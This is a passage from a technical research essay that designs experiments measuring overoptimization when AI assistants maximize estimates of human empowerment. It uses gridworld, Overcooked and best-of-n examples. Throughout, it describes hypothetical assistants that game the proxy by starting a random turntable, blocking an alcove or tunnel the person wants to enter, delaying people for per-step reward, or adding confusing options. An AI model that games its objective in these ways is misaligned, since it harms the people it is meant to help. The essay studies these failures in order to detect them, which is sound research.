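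Sampled estimates of information can also count the effect of noise as control, because an estimator can detect noise only if the same action sequence runs more than once. With five actions, five moves and 1,000 rollouts, about 73% of the rollouts use a sequence that no other rollout shares. A simple estimator finds no variation in the outcome for those sequences. At ten moves almost every sequence is unique, and the estimate is effectively entropic choice.

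### Learning effective empowerment from experience

The contrastive method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* needs neither a simulator nor a model of the environment. It is called ESR, for Empowerment via Successor Representations, and it trains neural networks to produce three vectors:

- φ(s, a_R, a_H) represents the current state together with the assistant's action and the person's action.
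- φ′(s, a_R) represents the same moment without the person's action.
- ψ(g) represents a future state g.

Training uses batches of recorded moments, each paired with a state that followed it some random number of steps later. The networks learn to match each moment with its own future among all the futures in the batch, by raising the inner product of true pairs and lowering that of false ones. After training, φ·ψ(g) approximates the logarithm of how much likelier g is after this state and these actions than it is overall, up to a constant. The product φ′·ψ(g) approximates the same quantity when the person's action is unknown. The assistant's reward is the difference:

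r = (φ(s, a_R, a_H) − φ′(s, a_R)) · ψ(g) ≈ log[P(g | s, a_R, a_H) / P(g | s, a_R)] + constant

If a person at a fork is equally likely to go either way, and each way leads to a different room, learning their action doubles the probability of the room they end up in. The reward, apart from the constant, is then log 2, or 1 bit. If the assistant has walled off one branch, so that the person ends up in the same room whatever they try, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. The average reward over what actually happens estimates effective empowerment.

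Myers and colleagues report that each run took 5 to 10 hours on a professional graphics card. Yang and colleagues trained two simulated humans and an assistant for one gridworld layout and one objective in 55 seconds. The comparison is rough because the environments and hardware differ, but an experiment with many proxies and many levels of pressure would need far less compute with rollouts.

The constant comes from the training method and doesn't depend on the person. Myers and colleagues point out that it doesn't change which policy is best. That is true if every episode has the same length. But if an episode ends when the person reaches their goal, a positive constant adds reward for each extra step, so the assistant gains by delaying them. An experimenter can avoid the problem by fixing the episode length.

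Effective empowerment also gives strange results for competent people. It is zero for someone who has one fixed goal and always takes the best route, wherever they are and whatever the assistant does. Such a person always takes the same action in a given state, so the action carries no information. To be useful, ESR needs a simulated human whose goals vary from episode to episode or who makes mistakes.

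### Scoring goals instead of states

To compute the power measure of Heitzig and Potham, a program works out C_g(s), the discounted probability that the person attains goal g from state s, for each goal on a list. C_g is 1 if the goal is already met and 0 if the episode is over without it. Otherwise it is γ, a discount factor slightly below 1, times the average value of C_g in the next state. The person's power is then

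I(s) = log2 Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ

with ζ = 2 as the natural choice. In a small environment where episodes end, a program can compute this by working backward from the final states. It needs a model of the environment and a model of how the person would act for each goal, and the work grows with the number of goals times the number of states.

The measure rewards reliability and also accounts for a person's mistakes in choosing. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who faces k options and is e^β times as likely to pick the intended option as any given alternative. The measure is highest at about k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is 19 for β = 3 and ζ = 2. Beyond that number the score falls, while channel capacity keeps rising with every option added. An assistant that maximized channel capacity could therefore keep adding options while this other reasonable measure of the person's power declined.

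An empowerment estimate depends on the goal list and the model of the person. Suppose somebody replaces the goal "be in the kitchen" with eight goals for eight spots in the kitchen. The estimate for someone who can reach all eight spots rises by up to 3 bits, even though they can't do anything new. Similarly, if the person is wrongly modeled as knowing about a hidden door, the estimate will count the rooms behind it as attainable. Heitzig and Potham warn that convenient but inaccurate models and goal sets could lead to "wishful thinking".

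### Empowerment in text

None of these calculations is practical for language-model assistants in its original form. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) starts from the idea that a person writing predictable text has little influence over what comes next. The assistant should therefore write that text and then stop, so that the person makes the next real decision.

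The procedure cuts a document at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely the actual continuation is. It selects the longest continuation whose negative log-likelihood stays below a threshold η, and the assistant learns to suggest that text. In the simulated coding experiments η was 0.32, so the whole continuation needed a probability of at least 80%. In the study with human programmers η was 4, so the minimum was 1 in 16.

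The objective uses an upper bound on empowerment. The information that the person's next word carries about the future text can't exceed the entropy of that word, and the model's surprise at the word they wrote is a one-sample estimate of this entropy. The bound is loose. The name of a variable, for example, is often hard to predict but makes no difference to what a program does. The choice between "less than" and "less than or equal to" may be fairly predictable and still decide whether the program works.

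It is also an awkward proxy for studying overoptimization. The threshold only selects training examples, so the experimenter would have to add a score for the assistant's suggestions to plot against optimization pressure. Exact empowerment isn't available for open-ended text either.

### A floor that moves by itself

A person stands in the middle of a row of five cells, numbered −2 to 2, and can step left, stay put or step right. The assistant can switch on a turntable that moves them to one of the five cells at random, whatever they do. The horizon is one step.

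On the still floor, random moves lead to −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. On the turntable it is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2. The score triples, although the person has lost all control. The other measures, with logarithms in base 2, give:

| Measure | Still floor | Turntable |
|---|---|---|
| Exact empowerment | 1.58 | 0 |
| Logarithm of distinct end cells | 1.58 | 2.32 |
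| Variance of end position | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Entropic choice | 1.58 | 2.32 |
| Immediate choice | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Effective empowerment | 1.58 | 0 |
| Power over goals (ζ = 2) | 1.58 | −2.32 |
| Success at a goal drawn from the five cells | 60% | 20% |

In the last two rows, the person has five possible goals, one for being in each cell after the step, and power is calculated without regard to delay. On the turntable, each goal has a probability of 1/5, so the sum is 5 × 1/25 = 0.2, and its logarithm is negative. The turntable scores higher on the count, the variance and entropic choice, the two floors tie on immediate choice, and the still floor scores higher on the other three measures.

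### Three curves instead of two

Gao and colleagues needed only two curves, one for the proxy and one for the gold measure, because all their overoptimization came from estimator error. An empowerment proxy can also fail through objective mismatch, when empowerment itself diverges from the person's success. Two curves aren't enough to distinguish these causes, since in both cases the estimate rises while the person's success falls.

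The main proposal here is therefore to plot a third curve, for exact empowerment, between the other two. The assistant optimizes the estimate. At each level of optimization pressure, the experimenter computes the exact empowerment of the states the assistant brings about and measures how often the person succeeds at held-out goals, which were not used to train the assistant or build the estimator. If exact empowerment falls while the estimate rises, the cause is estimator error. If exact empowerment rises while success falls, the cause is objective mismatch.

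The row of cells can serve as a test. Suppose that the person starts with a block on either side and can only stay put. Of the assistant's possible plans, 69% change nothing, 30% clear the blocks away and 1% start the turntable. The assistant draws n plans and keeps the one with the highest variance:

| n | Estimate (variance) | Exact empowerment (bits) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 32% |
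| 10 | 0.78 | 1.39 | 55% |
| 64 | 1.30 | 0.83 | 41% |
| 512 | 1.99 | 0.01 | 20% |

Up to n = 10, more optimization pressure mostly helps the assistant find a plan that clears the blocks. Beyond that, it increasingly finds plans that use the turntable. Exact empowerment and success both peak at n = 10 and then fall while the estimate keeps rising, which is the pattern of estimator error. A plot of only the variance and the success rate would show the same peak without explaining it, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that empowerment is a bad objective.

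An experiment can produce the opposite pattern by placing the person in an open room beside a one-cell alcove that they want to enter. Once inside, they can only stay or step back out, so their empowerment over one move is 1 bit. If the assistant first slides a block into the alcove, the person remains at its mouth and can stay or move to any of three free neighboring cells, so their empowerment is 2 bits. An assistant that maximizes the sum of the person's exact empowerment over the coming steps will therefore block the alcove. Estimated and exact empowerment both rise, while the person's success at entering the alcove drops from 100% to 0%. Franzmeyer and colleagues saw one of their assistants block a hallway for much the same reason.

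Both causes can operate in one run, and the positions of the peaks help to separate them. If success peaks at n = 20 and exact empowerment peaks at n = 200, objective mismatch causes the decline in success between those points. Beyond n = 200, the two causes are mixed. To separate them, the experimenter can add a second run in which the assistant optimizes exact empowerment directly. Any fall in success in that run is due to mismatch alone, and the difference in success between the two runs at equal KL divergence shows how much the estimator's errors reduce it.

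Heitzig and Potham cite both causes when they recommend maximizing human power only softly. They write that some actions may merely seem empowering, either because the model is wrong or because the measure misses some aspect of power. Their argument doesn't establish which would cause trouble first, but the three curves could show that in a given environment.

The comparison is fair only if the exact curve measures the quantity that the proxy estimates. ESR estimates effective empowerment, so its exact counterpart is the same mutual information, computed from the simulated human's known behavior and averaged over the goals they might have. If ESR were compared with channel capacity instead, even a perfect estimate would appear to have a large error, because the two quantities are defined differently. The estimates also have different units, so each curve should start from zero at the base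 policy, as Gao and colleagues' curves did.

Some of the data for such a plot already exist. Yang and colleagues show estimated empowerment and reward side by side during training, in grids small enough that one could probably compute exact empowerment at short horizons. The plots lack a curve for empowerment that doesn't depend on an estimator.

### What to vary in place of reward-model size

Gao and colleagues made their proxies better or worse by changing the number of parameters and the number of labeled comparisons. In ESR, the size of the networks, or the length of the vectors they produce (100 numbers in Myers and colleagues' experiments), corresponds closely to the number of parameters, and the amount of recorded experience corresponds closely to the number of comparisons. An important difference is that Gao and colleagues froze their proxies before optimization began, whereas ESR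 keeps retraining its networks on whatever the assistant does, so an error that the assistant exploits may later be corrected. To copy the original design, an experimenter would train the networks on the base policy's experience, freeze them and then apply optimization pressure. Comparing the results with those of ESR as published would show how much the retraining helps.

For the scores based on rollouts, the natural setting to vary is the number of rollouts, but increasing it removes only part of the error. With 10 rollouts, the estimated variance has a standard deviation of 0.18 on the still floor and 0.61 on the turntable, so the errors are larger in the worse state, and selection tends to pick the overestimates. More rollouts shrink these errors, but the average estimates stay at 0.67 and 2, so an assistant with unlimited rollouts still prefers the turntable. If the peak doesn't move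 as the number of rollouts increases, the formula is probably at fault rather than the sampling.

For exact capacity and for power over goals, the corresponding setting is the quality of the model. An experimenter could learn the model from different amounts of recorded play, or corrupt a correct one, for instance by understating how slippery some cells are. With Heitzig and Potham's measure, the experimenter could also vary the person's assumed competence.

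Unlike the number of rollouts, the horizon changes what the score measures as well as how accurate it is. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested an assistant using Du and colleagues' method at horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps on two tasks. In one, the assistant had to hold a door open, and in the other it had to avoid blocking a dead end that the person wanted to enter. At 1 step it left the dead end clear but didn't open the door. At 3 steps it opened the door but blocked the dead end, and at 12 steps it failed at both. A longer horizon is therefore not necessarily a better proxy, and it shouldn't share an axis with the number of rollouts.

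It is safer to compute the estimate and exact empowerment at the same horizon and to repeat the experiment at several horizons. Then, if the person's goals are 12 moves away and the score covers only the next 3, the loss will correctly count as objective mismatch, because even a perfect estimate of 3-step empowerment would miss those goals. Plotting exact empowerment at a longer horizon as an extra line would show how much of the mismatch comes from the short horizon, which would help test Cannell's prediction that the harm should shrink as the horizon grows.

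## Success on held-out goals as the gold measure

The third curve, the person's success, is useful only if it can diverge from exact empowerment. Some natural ways of measuring success make divergence nearly impossible, so what the experiment can find depends heavily on the goals, the test bed and the simulated human.

### One trial

In each trial, the experimenter draws a layout and a goal, gives the goal to the simulated human but not to the assistant, and lets both act until the human reaches the goal or time runs out. The gold measure is the average over goals,

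S = Σ p(g) · P(the human reaches g within D steps)

where p(g) is how often goal g comes up and D is the deadline. On a 25-cell grid there is no need to sample goals, because the experimenter can run every one and weight the results by p(g).

Removing the goal from the assistant's observations is not enough to hide it. In Du and colleagues' Lunar Lander experiments, the assistant could not observe the landing site, but its reward depended on landing there and it had access to the player's last 20 inputs. An assistant trained this way can learn to infer the goal from the player's steering, and that part of its usefulness is unrelated to empowerment. For an overoptimization curve, the assistant's reward should contain only the proxy.

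The estimator must not have access to the evaluation goals either. ESR, for example, learns from the recorded behavior of a person pursuing goals. If that person only wanted cells in the left half of the grid, the evaluation should include goals in the right half. Tuning can also leak information. Du and colleagues tried weights between 0.00001 and 10 for the empowerment term in Lunar Lander and kept the one that performed best. That is a sensible way to build an assistant, but an experimenter who chose the horizon or the number of rollouts this way would be applying selection pressure to the gold measure, so tuning needs its own set of goals.

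Each trial ends in success or failure, so measured success rates are noisy. At a success rate of 50%, the 100 trials that Du and colleagues ran per condition give a standard error of 5 percentage points, and 1,600 trials would reduce it to 1.25. Reusing the same layouts, goals and random seeds at every level of optimization pressure should make the differences between levels less noisy.

### The block-moving gridworld

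Du and colleagues' gridworld is the obvious place to start because it is small enough for exact calculation. In one version, blocks box the simulated human in at the center, and in another, two blocks trap them in a corner. With two blocks on a 5×5 grid, there are 6,900 arrangements of the person and the blocks, which a program can easily enumerate. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also used versions with 5, 7 and 10 blocks. Ten blocks give about 49 million arrangements, so computing exact empowerment takes much less computation in the versions with fewer blocks.

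Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, generate random 5×5 layouts with different numbers of walls and boxes. When the person reaches a goal, a new one appears at another open cell, so each episode gives a count of goals reached. This makes it easier to detect an assistant that helps at first and later gets in the way. The layouts include a bystander, whom an experimenter could leave out. In one version the assistant can only push adjacent boxes, in another it can also pull them, and in a third it can move any box from anywhere. The push-only assistant cannot undo some mistakes, such as pushing a box into a corner, so its overoptimization may do lasting damage.

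### Overcooked with more than one dish

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the cooperative video game Overcooked. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points, as often as they can in 400 steps. The five layouts pose different problems:

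- In Cramped Room, the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook an advantage at different tasks.
- In Coordination Ring, the cooks share a single loop of free cells.
- In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a dish alone.
- In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them around it.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) added four more layouts. One of these, Bottleneck, has a corridor that only one cook can pass through at a time, so an assistant could easily block it by accident.

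Standard Overcooked has a serious drawback as a test of goal-agnostic help because the person always wants onion soup. An assistant that learns from this person has, in effect, already seen the evaluation goal. A high score would show that the assistant is a good partner for making onion soup, but not that it can help with a goal it has never seen.

The simplest remedy is to add recipes. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) notes that a newer version of the game supports tomatoes and user-defined orders. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) draws a recipe at random at the start of each episode and shows it on an indicator block, which a cook can see only from nearby. A recipe is any combination of three ingredients, with repeats allowed, so three kinds of ingredient give 10 recipes. An experimenter could use seven of these for training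 and hold out the other three.

In the game's Demo Cook layouts, only one cook sees the recipe. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses one of these layouts to test whether the other cook can infer the dish from the ingredients its partner carries and puts in the pot. In an experiment with an empowerment proxy, the simulated human would be the cook who sees the recipe, and the assistant would get no reward for guessing it correctly. The experimenter should leave out the optional button that reveals the recipe, so that the goal stays hidden from the assistant.

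Goals can also be kitchen states, such as "two onions in the left pot" or "a finished soup on the middle counter". These are more varied than recipes, but the simulated human needs a way to pursue each one. Carroll and colleagues wrote a planner that searches over steps like "get an onion" and "serve the dish", and an experimenter could give it other targets. But planning took so much computation that they could run their planning experiments on only two of the five layouts.

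Using recipes as held-out goals also requires a simulated human that can cook all of them, and Carroll and colleagues' recordings contain only onion soup. Agents trained together are a poor substitute because, as Gessler and colleagues found, they invent private signals, like putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. On the simpler Demo Cook layout, pairs trained together averaged 172 points, but the same agents averaged 36 with partners from other training runs. An assistant could look unhelpful merely because it doesn't know its simulated partner's signals.

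### Normalizing success

The raw success rate mixes the quality of the help with the difficulty of the layout. If the person would have reached 90% of the goals alone, a success rate of 80% means that the assistant did harm, but if blocks had sealed the person in, 80% would be very good. The usual correction is

normalized success = (S − S_none) / (S_known − S_none)

where S_none is the success rate without help and S_known is the rate with an assistant that has the same abilities and knows the goal. A score of 0 means the assistant made no difference, 1 means it did as well as one that knew the goal, and a negative score means the person would have been better off alone.

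"No help" needs a definition. Yang and colleagues use an assistant that acts at random as their no-assistance reference, but random moves can release a trapped person or get in someone's way. In the gridworld, an assistant that stands still is closer to no help. But in Coordination Ring, a motionless cook blocks one way around the loop, so it would be better to remove the assistant from the kitchen. In Forced Coordination, a person without a partner always scores zero.

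The upper reference should use the same simulated human as the other runs. Carroll and colleagues computed a "gold standard" by training a partner with the simulated human they used for evaluation. It scored lower than pairs of agents trained together, since the human's mistakes limit what any partner can achieve. When recipes are hidden, the reference partner should also know the recipe. Du and colleagues' equivalent in the gridworld is an oracle that knows the goal. It always succeeded, taking an average of 1.91 steps when the human started in the center and 4.1 when the human started in a corner.

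Normalizing each layout separately and then averaging can give a misleading result. Suppose the person in a sealed layout succeeds 0% of the time alone, 50% with the assistant and 100% with an assistant that knows the goal. In a nearly open layout, the rates are 90%, 80% and 100%. The normalized scores are 0.5 and −1, which average −0.25, although the assistant raised success by 50 points in one layout and lowered it by only 10 in the other. Averaging the raw rates before normalizing gives (65 − 45)/(100 − 45) = 0.36, a fairer summary. The loss in the open layout is still worth reporting separately.

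The success rate alone can also hide delays. Du and colleagues allowed 1,000 steps for trips that take fewer than ten, so a person failed only when something blocked them more or less permanently. An overoptimized assistant that made every trip five times longer would still score 100%. The mean number of steps shows such delays, but they computed it after removing failed trials, which favors methods that fail on the hard cases. A tighter deadline solves both problems, for example three times the number of steps the person needs with an assistant that knows the goal. Alternatively, each success can count for γ^t, where t is the number of steps taken and γ is slightly below 1, so that failures count for zero and slow successes count for less than quick ones.

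### When success is almost the same thing as empowerment

Suppose that every one of N cells is equally likely to be the goal, moves always work as intended, the person always takes the shortest route, and the deadline equals the empowerment horizon. If the person can reach m cells in time, their empowerment is E = log2 m and their average success is m/N. So

S = 2^E / N

On a 25-cell grid, going from 5 reachable cells to 10 adds one bit of empowerment and raises success from 20% to 40%. No change can raise one and lower the other, so if an assistant optimizes an estimate of empowerment and success falls, the estimate must have been wrong. The curve can therefore show estimator error but not objective mismatch. A researcher who ran only this version might conclude that exact empowerment is a safe objective, even though the design guaranteed that result.

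Heitzig and Potham prove a one-step version of this that allows for noise. If each goal is a single end state and the person always picks the action most likely to reach it, the logarithm of the summed success probabilities is at least the channel capacity E. Average success over the N goals is therefore at least 2^E / N. On the slippery floor described earlier, where the person lands in the intended one of two cells 90% of the time, capacity is 0.53 bits, so the bound is 72% and actual success is 90%. The inequality can fail if the person sometimes chooses the wrong action, because channel capacity doesn't account for such mistakes.

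Noise weakens the link between empowerment and average success across goals but doesn't eliminate it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* simulates 50,000 random one-step situations with eight actions and five outcomes. Every outcome is a possible goal, and the person always picks the best action. Within groups of 50 situations, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between exact empowerment and a score that rises with average success was 0.58, so the two measures put a pair of situations in the same order about 79% of the time. The disagreements come from how the two measures treat unreliable control, and they are little evidence of whether people want what empowerment favors.

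### Goals that can reveal a mismatch

Real goals aren't spread evenly over everything a person could bring about. Suppose a hallway connects a room with 12 cells on the left to a room with 8 cells on the right, and the assistant can open only one of the two doors. Ignoring the hallway itself, the left door gives the person 3.58 bits of empowerment and the right door gives 3, so an assistant that maximizes exact empowerment opens the left door whatever the person's goals are. If goals are uniform over the 20 cells, the success rate is 60% with the left door open and 40% with the right. If 80% of the goals are in the right-hand room, the rates are 20% and 80%.

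In the extreme case, most of what the person can influence is irrelevant to any goal. *Goal Revelation* gives an example with four goals and three moves. The assistant can either let the person move to their goals or turn on a panel of seven irrelevant switches. With the panel on, the person can flip one switch or none on each move, which gives 8 choices per move and 9 bits over three moves. With the goals available, only 13 histories are possible (reaching one of four goals on one of three moves, or reaching none), which gives 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment turns on the panel, and success falls from 100% to 0%. In the gridworld, the experimenter could reproduce this by adding loose objects that the person can push but that are never part of a goal.

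A third kind of goal, like entering the alcove described earlier, requires the person to give up options. Take a tunnel one cell wide and three cells deep in the wall of a large room, and a horizon of two moves:

| Person's position | Cells within two moves | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 13 | 3.70 |
| Tunnel mouth, tunnel open | 11 | 3.46 |
| Tunnel mouth, tunnel blocked | 9 | 3.17 |
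| First cell inside | 7 | 2.81 |
| Second cell inside | 4 | 2.00 |
| Dead end | 3 | 1.58 |

Suppose the person wants to sit at the dead end. Blocking the tunnel lowers their empowerment by 0.29 bits for each step they spend at its mouth, but a person waiting outside has 1.59 bits more than one who has arrived. An assistant that maximizes the sum of exact empowerment will therefore block the tunnel if it expects the person to go in and stay, and leave it open if it expects them only to walk past. Its behavior depends on its model of the person, even though it never tries to learn the goal. The kitchen equivalent of a dead end might be a goal of finishing with nothing left on the counters, since the person could still use every onion or dish within reach.

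Goals that cost the person options should have their own curve. If tunnel cells make up 3 of 25 equally likely goals, failing at all of them lowers average success by at most 12 percentage points, and gains on other goals can easily hide that drop. The extra curves take little work when the proxy doesn't depend on the person's actual goals, as with rollouts of random moves, because the experimenter can reuse the same assistants and rerun only the simulated human with uniform, concentrated and option-costing goals. ESR takes more work because its estimate depends on the goals the person was pursuing while it learned.

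The uniform version is still worth running as a control for estimator error.

### What the theorem guarantees

Rearranged, the bound that Myers and colleagues proved in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* says

J ≥ (e/β) · √E

where J is the person's average reward, E is effective empowerment in nats, and β is how reliably the person picks better actions. It might seem to rule out overoptimization by an assistant that maximizes exact effective empowerment, but it doesn't, and its assumptions resemble the circular setup above.

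The theorem assumes that a person's reward assigns a weight to every state, that the weights add up to a fixed total, and that every such combination is equally likely (a uniform distribution over a simplex). With 25 states, a person's favorite state has on average only about 15% of the total weight, so these people's preferences are spread over many states. Every state must also have some chance of coming up later, and the horizon must be long enough. The theorem also assumes that the person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value takes into account how the assistant actually behaves.

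The proof has two main steps. First, the horizon is so long that the person's present actions are related to the distant future only through what the person wants, so the actions can't carry more information about that future than about the person's reward. Second, a person who chooses in this way acts almost at random unless some actions are clearly more valuable than others, which limits the information the actions carry about the reward to at most (β·J/e)². Together, these steps give the theorem, E ≤ (β·J/e)².

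J can fall while its floor rises. Suppose β = 5 and an assistant achieves E = 0.5 nats and J = 0.80 under light optimization pressure, then E = 1 and J = 0.60 under heavier pressure. The floor has risen from 0.38 to 0.54 and the theorem holds at both points, yet the person is worse off. The proof assumes that J lies between 0 and 1, so the floor forces J close to its maximum only when E approaches (β/e)², which is 3.4 nats for β = 5. For a more reliable person with β = 20, E would have to approach 54 nats, and the floor at E = 1 is only 0.14. At a given level of effective empowerment, the guarantee is therefore weakest for the most reliable people.

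The theorem's assumption that the person knows how the assistant behaves also matters. *Goal Revelation* describes an interface with two goals that gives the person what they intended 90% of the time and otherwise does something unrelated to either goal. If someone swaps the two goals' outcomes and the person keeps acting as before, the result still carries 0.9 bits of information about the goal, but success drops from 90% to 0%. A person who understood the swap could choose the opposite option. Most simulated humans in these experiments have fixed habits, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

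### Choosing the simulated human

An optimal planner is the easiest simulated human to interpret. Yang and colleagues use A* search, a standard method for finding shortest paths, so their simulated user goes around an obstacle whenever it can and fails only when the goal is unreachable or too far away. But because the planner never makes mistakes, its success is as close to empowerment as it can be. Du and colleagues' greedy human heads straight for the goal and may stop at a block even when a detour exists. It needs more help, so an assistant can look useful by removing obstacles that a sensible person would have walked around.

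Noise in a person's choices can also make empowerment and success diverge. If a person is again e³ ≈ 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular alternative, they pick correctly 95% of the time with two options and 51% of the time with 20. An assistant that adds 18 options to the original two therefore raises empowerment from 1 bit to 4.3 bits, but nearly halves the success rate of someone who wanted one of the original two.

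The type of mistake the simulated human makes matters too. For Lunar Lander, Du and colleagues trained a pilot that knew the landing site, then made three imperfect versions of that pilot. The "laggy" pilot repeats its last action with probability 0.85, the "noisy" pilot takes a wrong action with probability 0.3, and the "sensor" pilot steers sideways but never uses the main engine. Without help, the original pilot landed 58.2% of the time, the laggy and noisy pilots each landed about 12% of the time, and the sensor pilot never landed. One noise setting can't represent all three kinds of error, so an experiment should include at least two.

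Cloned humans are more realistic. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people for each layout and split the games into two halves. They trained a separate network to copy the players' moves in each half, then used one clone to train assistants and the other to test them. An empowerment experiment that trains the assistant with a clone should use the same split, or the assistant may learn the quirks of the clone used to test it.

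The clones played significantly worse than people on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Some got stuck repeating one action, so Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made them act randomly when stuck. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports clones that stayed in one spot most of the time.

This is a particular problem for measuring overoptimization because strong optimization pressure produces unusual arrangements of blocks or dishes that are absent from the clone's training data. If success falls at high pressure, the assistant may have hindered the clone, or the clone may act poorly in unfamiliar states. Running the same assistants with a planner in place of the clone would help separate these explanations. If success falls with the clone but not with the planner, the clone is the more likely cause.

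Real people also adapt. Yang and colleagues keep the simulated humans' policies fixed and leave adaptive ones for future work. An experiment could add adaptation by freezing the assistant at each level of pressure, retraining the simulated human to pursue its goals alongside that assistant, and measuring success again. The difference between the two measurements would show how much of the harm a person could learn to work around. The assistant has to stay frozen because if both sides learned together, they could develop private signals, as Gessler and colleagues' agents did.

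### Other things to record

Success on a held-out goal doesn't show how much of the work the person did. Du and colleagues describe a person whose way down a hallway is blocked by heavy objects. A robot could clear a path, or it could pick the person up and carry them. Both count as success on the gold measure, even though the person walks only in the first case.

When the person and the assistant control the same device, as in Lunar Lander, the experimenter can count how often the device does something other than what the person commanded. In a shared workspace, the nearest equivalent is the share of the person's attempted moves that fail because of the assistant. Du and colleagues also asked their 20 human participants whether the copilot often overrode useful controls. On a seven-point scale, the average answer was 4.5 with the empowerment bonus and 5.35 without it, a difference that was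 not statistically significant. Both averages are above the midpoint, so even the copilot with the bonus seemed to override people fairly often.

A second measure is success after the assistant leaves. The experimenter removes the assistant partway through the episode, gives the simulated human a new goal and compares the human's success with that in an untouched copy of the starting layout. This would expose an assistant that holds a door open only while it is present, or one that leaves blocks in bad places. Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging dependence on the assistant through the objective itself, by making the system assume a small chance that it will become an agent that acts randomly or even minimizes human power.

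If the simulated human is fixed, removing the assistant tests only the state of the world, because the human's skills cannot decline. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well chat assistants support human agency, cites the concern that people who rely on language models will do fewer thinking tasks themselves and become less capable. Testing for this effect would require a simulated human that learns during the episodes with the assistant and then works alone.

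Testing with real users is the strongest test and the most expensive. Myers and colleagues used only simulated humans, which they list as a limitation. Carroll and colleagues also tested with real people. Assistants trained with a clone still tended to do better than assistants trained only with each other, but the advantage was smaller than in simulation, and the clones predicted real people's moves much less well. Simulated humans may therefore be good enough to rank assistants, but not to locate the peak exactly for real people.

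Measuring a full curve with people would take too many sessions, so it makes sense to locate the peak in simulation and then test users at three levels of pressure: none, the simulated peak and a level well beyond it. Du and colleagues' study is a useful template. Each participant practiced for 25 episodes and then played 50 with each of two copilots, without knowing how they differed. Half the participants started with each copilot, so improvement with practice didn't favor either one. With 20 people, that gives 1,000 episodes per copilot, but one person's episodes resemble each other, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be for 1,000 independent trials. The experimenter could assign goals privately, as in the simulations, or let people choose their own. Assigned goals are easier to score, but chosen ones would show how often people actually want the equivalent of the dead end.

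## Ways to raise the optimization pressure

Once the experimenter has a proxy and a gold measure, they need a way to vary the optimization pressure and a number to measure it. There are at least five methods, each of which changes one quantity while keeping the others the same.

| Method | What changes | What stays the same | How to record the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Number of candidate plans | Base policy, simulations per plan | KL divergence of the selection |
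| KL-limited policy | Strength of preference for high scores | Base policy, estimator | KL divergence summed over the episode |
| Planning | Search depth or number of plans | Empowerment horizon, simulations per plan | Proxy score achieved in new episodes |
| Soft maximization | Inverse temperature | Action set, estimator | KL divergence from random choice |
| Reinforcement learning | Training steps | Starting policy, frozen estimator | KL divergence summed over the episode |

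### Best-of-n when the person and chance also act

If an experimenter runs n episodes in a gridworld and keeps the one with the highest empowerment, the selection is partly for luck, because each episode also depends on the person's moves and on chance events that the assistant can't control. Selecting among a chatbot's replies avoids this problem, because the model chooses the whole reply and can give a high-scoring one again.

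Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base policy chooses evenly between two plans. If the assistant clears the blocks, the person always ends up with 3 bits of empowerment. If it stands still, the person stumbles into the open by themselves in 10% of episodes and has 4 bits, and otherwise has 2, for an average of 2.2. The table compares copying the plan from the best single episode with choosing the plan that has the best average:

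| n | Score of the best episode | Result of repeating its plan | Result of choosing by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 3.14 | 2.82 | 2.95 |
| 20 | 3.64 | 2.49 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 3.99 | 2.20 | 3.00 |

The middle columns look just like overoptimization with a peak at n = 4, even though the empowerment values contain no error. Every 4-bit episode comes from standing still, so a large n nearly always selects the worse plan.

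*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes the same mistake in agents that learn by imitating recorded episodes with high rewards. In its gambling example, a safe action always pays 1, and a risky one pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. An agent that copies the episodes that paid 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has. The paper's remedy is to group episodes in a way that reveals nothing about chance events, then score each episode by its group's average. In the paper's test, this raised the average payoff from −0.02 to the maximum of 1.

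An experimenter with a simulator can average over luck directly:

1. Draw n plans from the base policy. A plan can be a fixed list of moves or a policy that reacts to the person. If the base policy is random, settle in advance which move it would make in each situation.
2. Run each plan in several simulations and average the proxy score. The simulated human in these runs must not pursue held-out goals.
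3. Commit to the plan with the highest average.
4. Measure the gold score, and the proxy score again, in new episodes with new random seeds.

Step 2 needs enough simulations of each plan. In the example above, standing still would be selected about 76% of the time at n = 100 with three simulations per plan, but less than 1% of the time with ten. Experimenters should therefore keep the number of simulations per plan the same as n rises and report it with the results.

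Rescoring in step 4 matters because the winning plan's selection score is probably too high. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that the winner of best-of-n outscores a new draw from the base policy with probability n/(n + 1), whatever the proxy, as long as ties are negligible. At n = 16 that is 94%. If the committed plan, once rescored, beats a new draw much less often than that, the selection scores were mostly noise.

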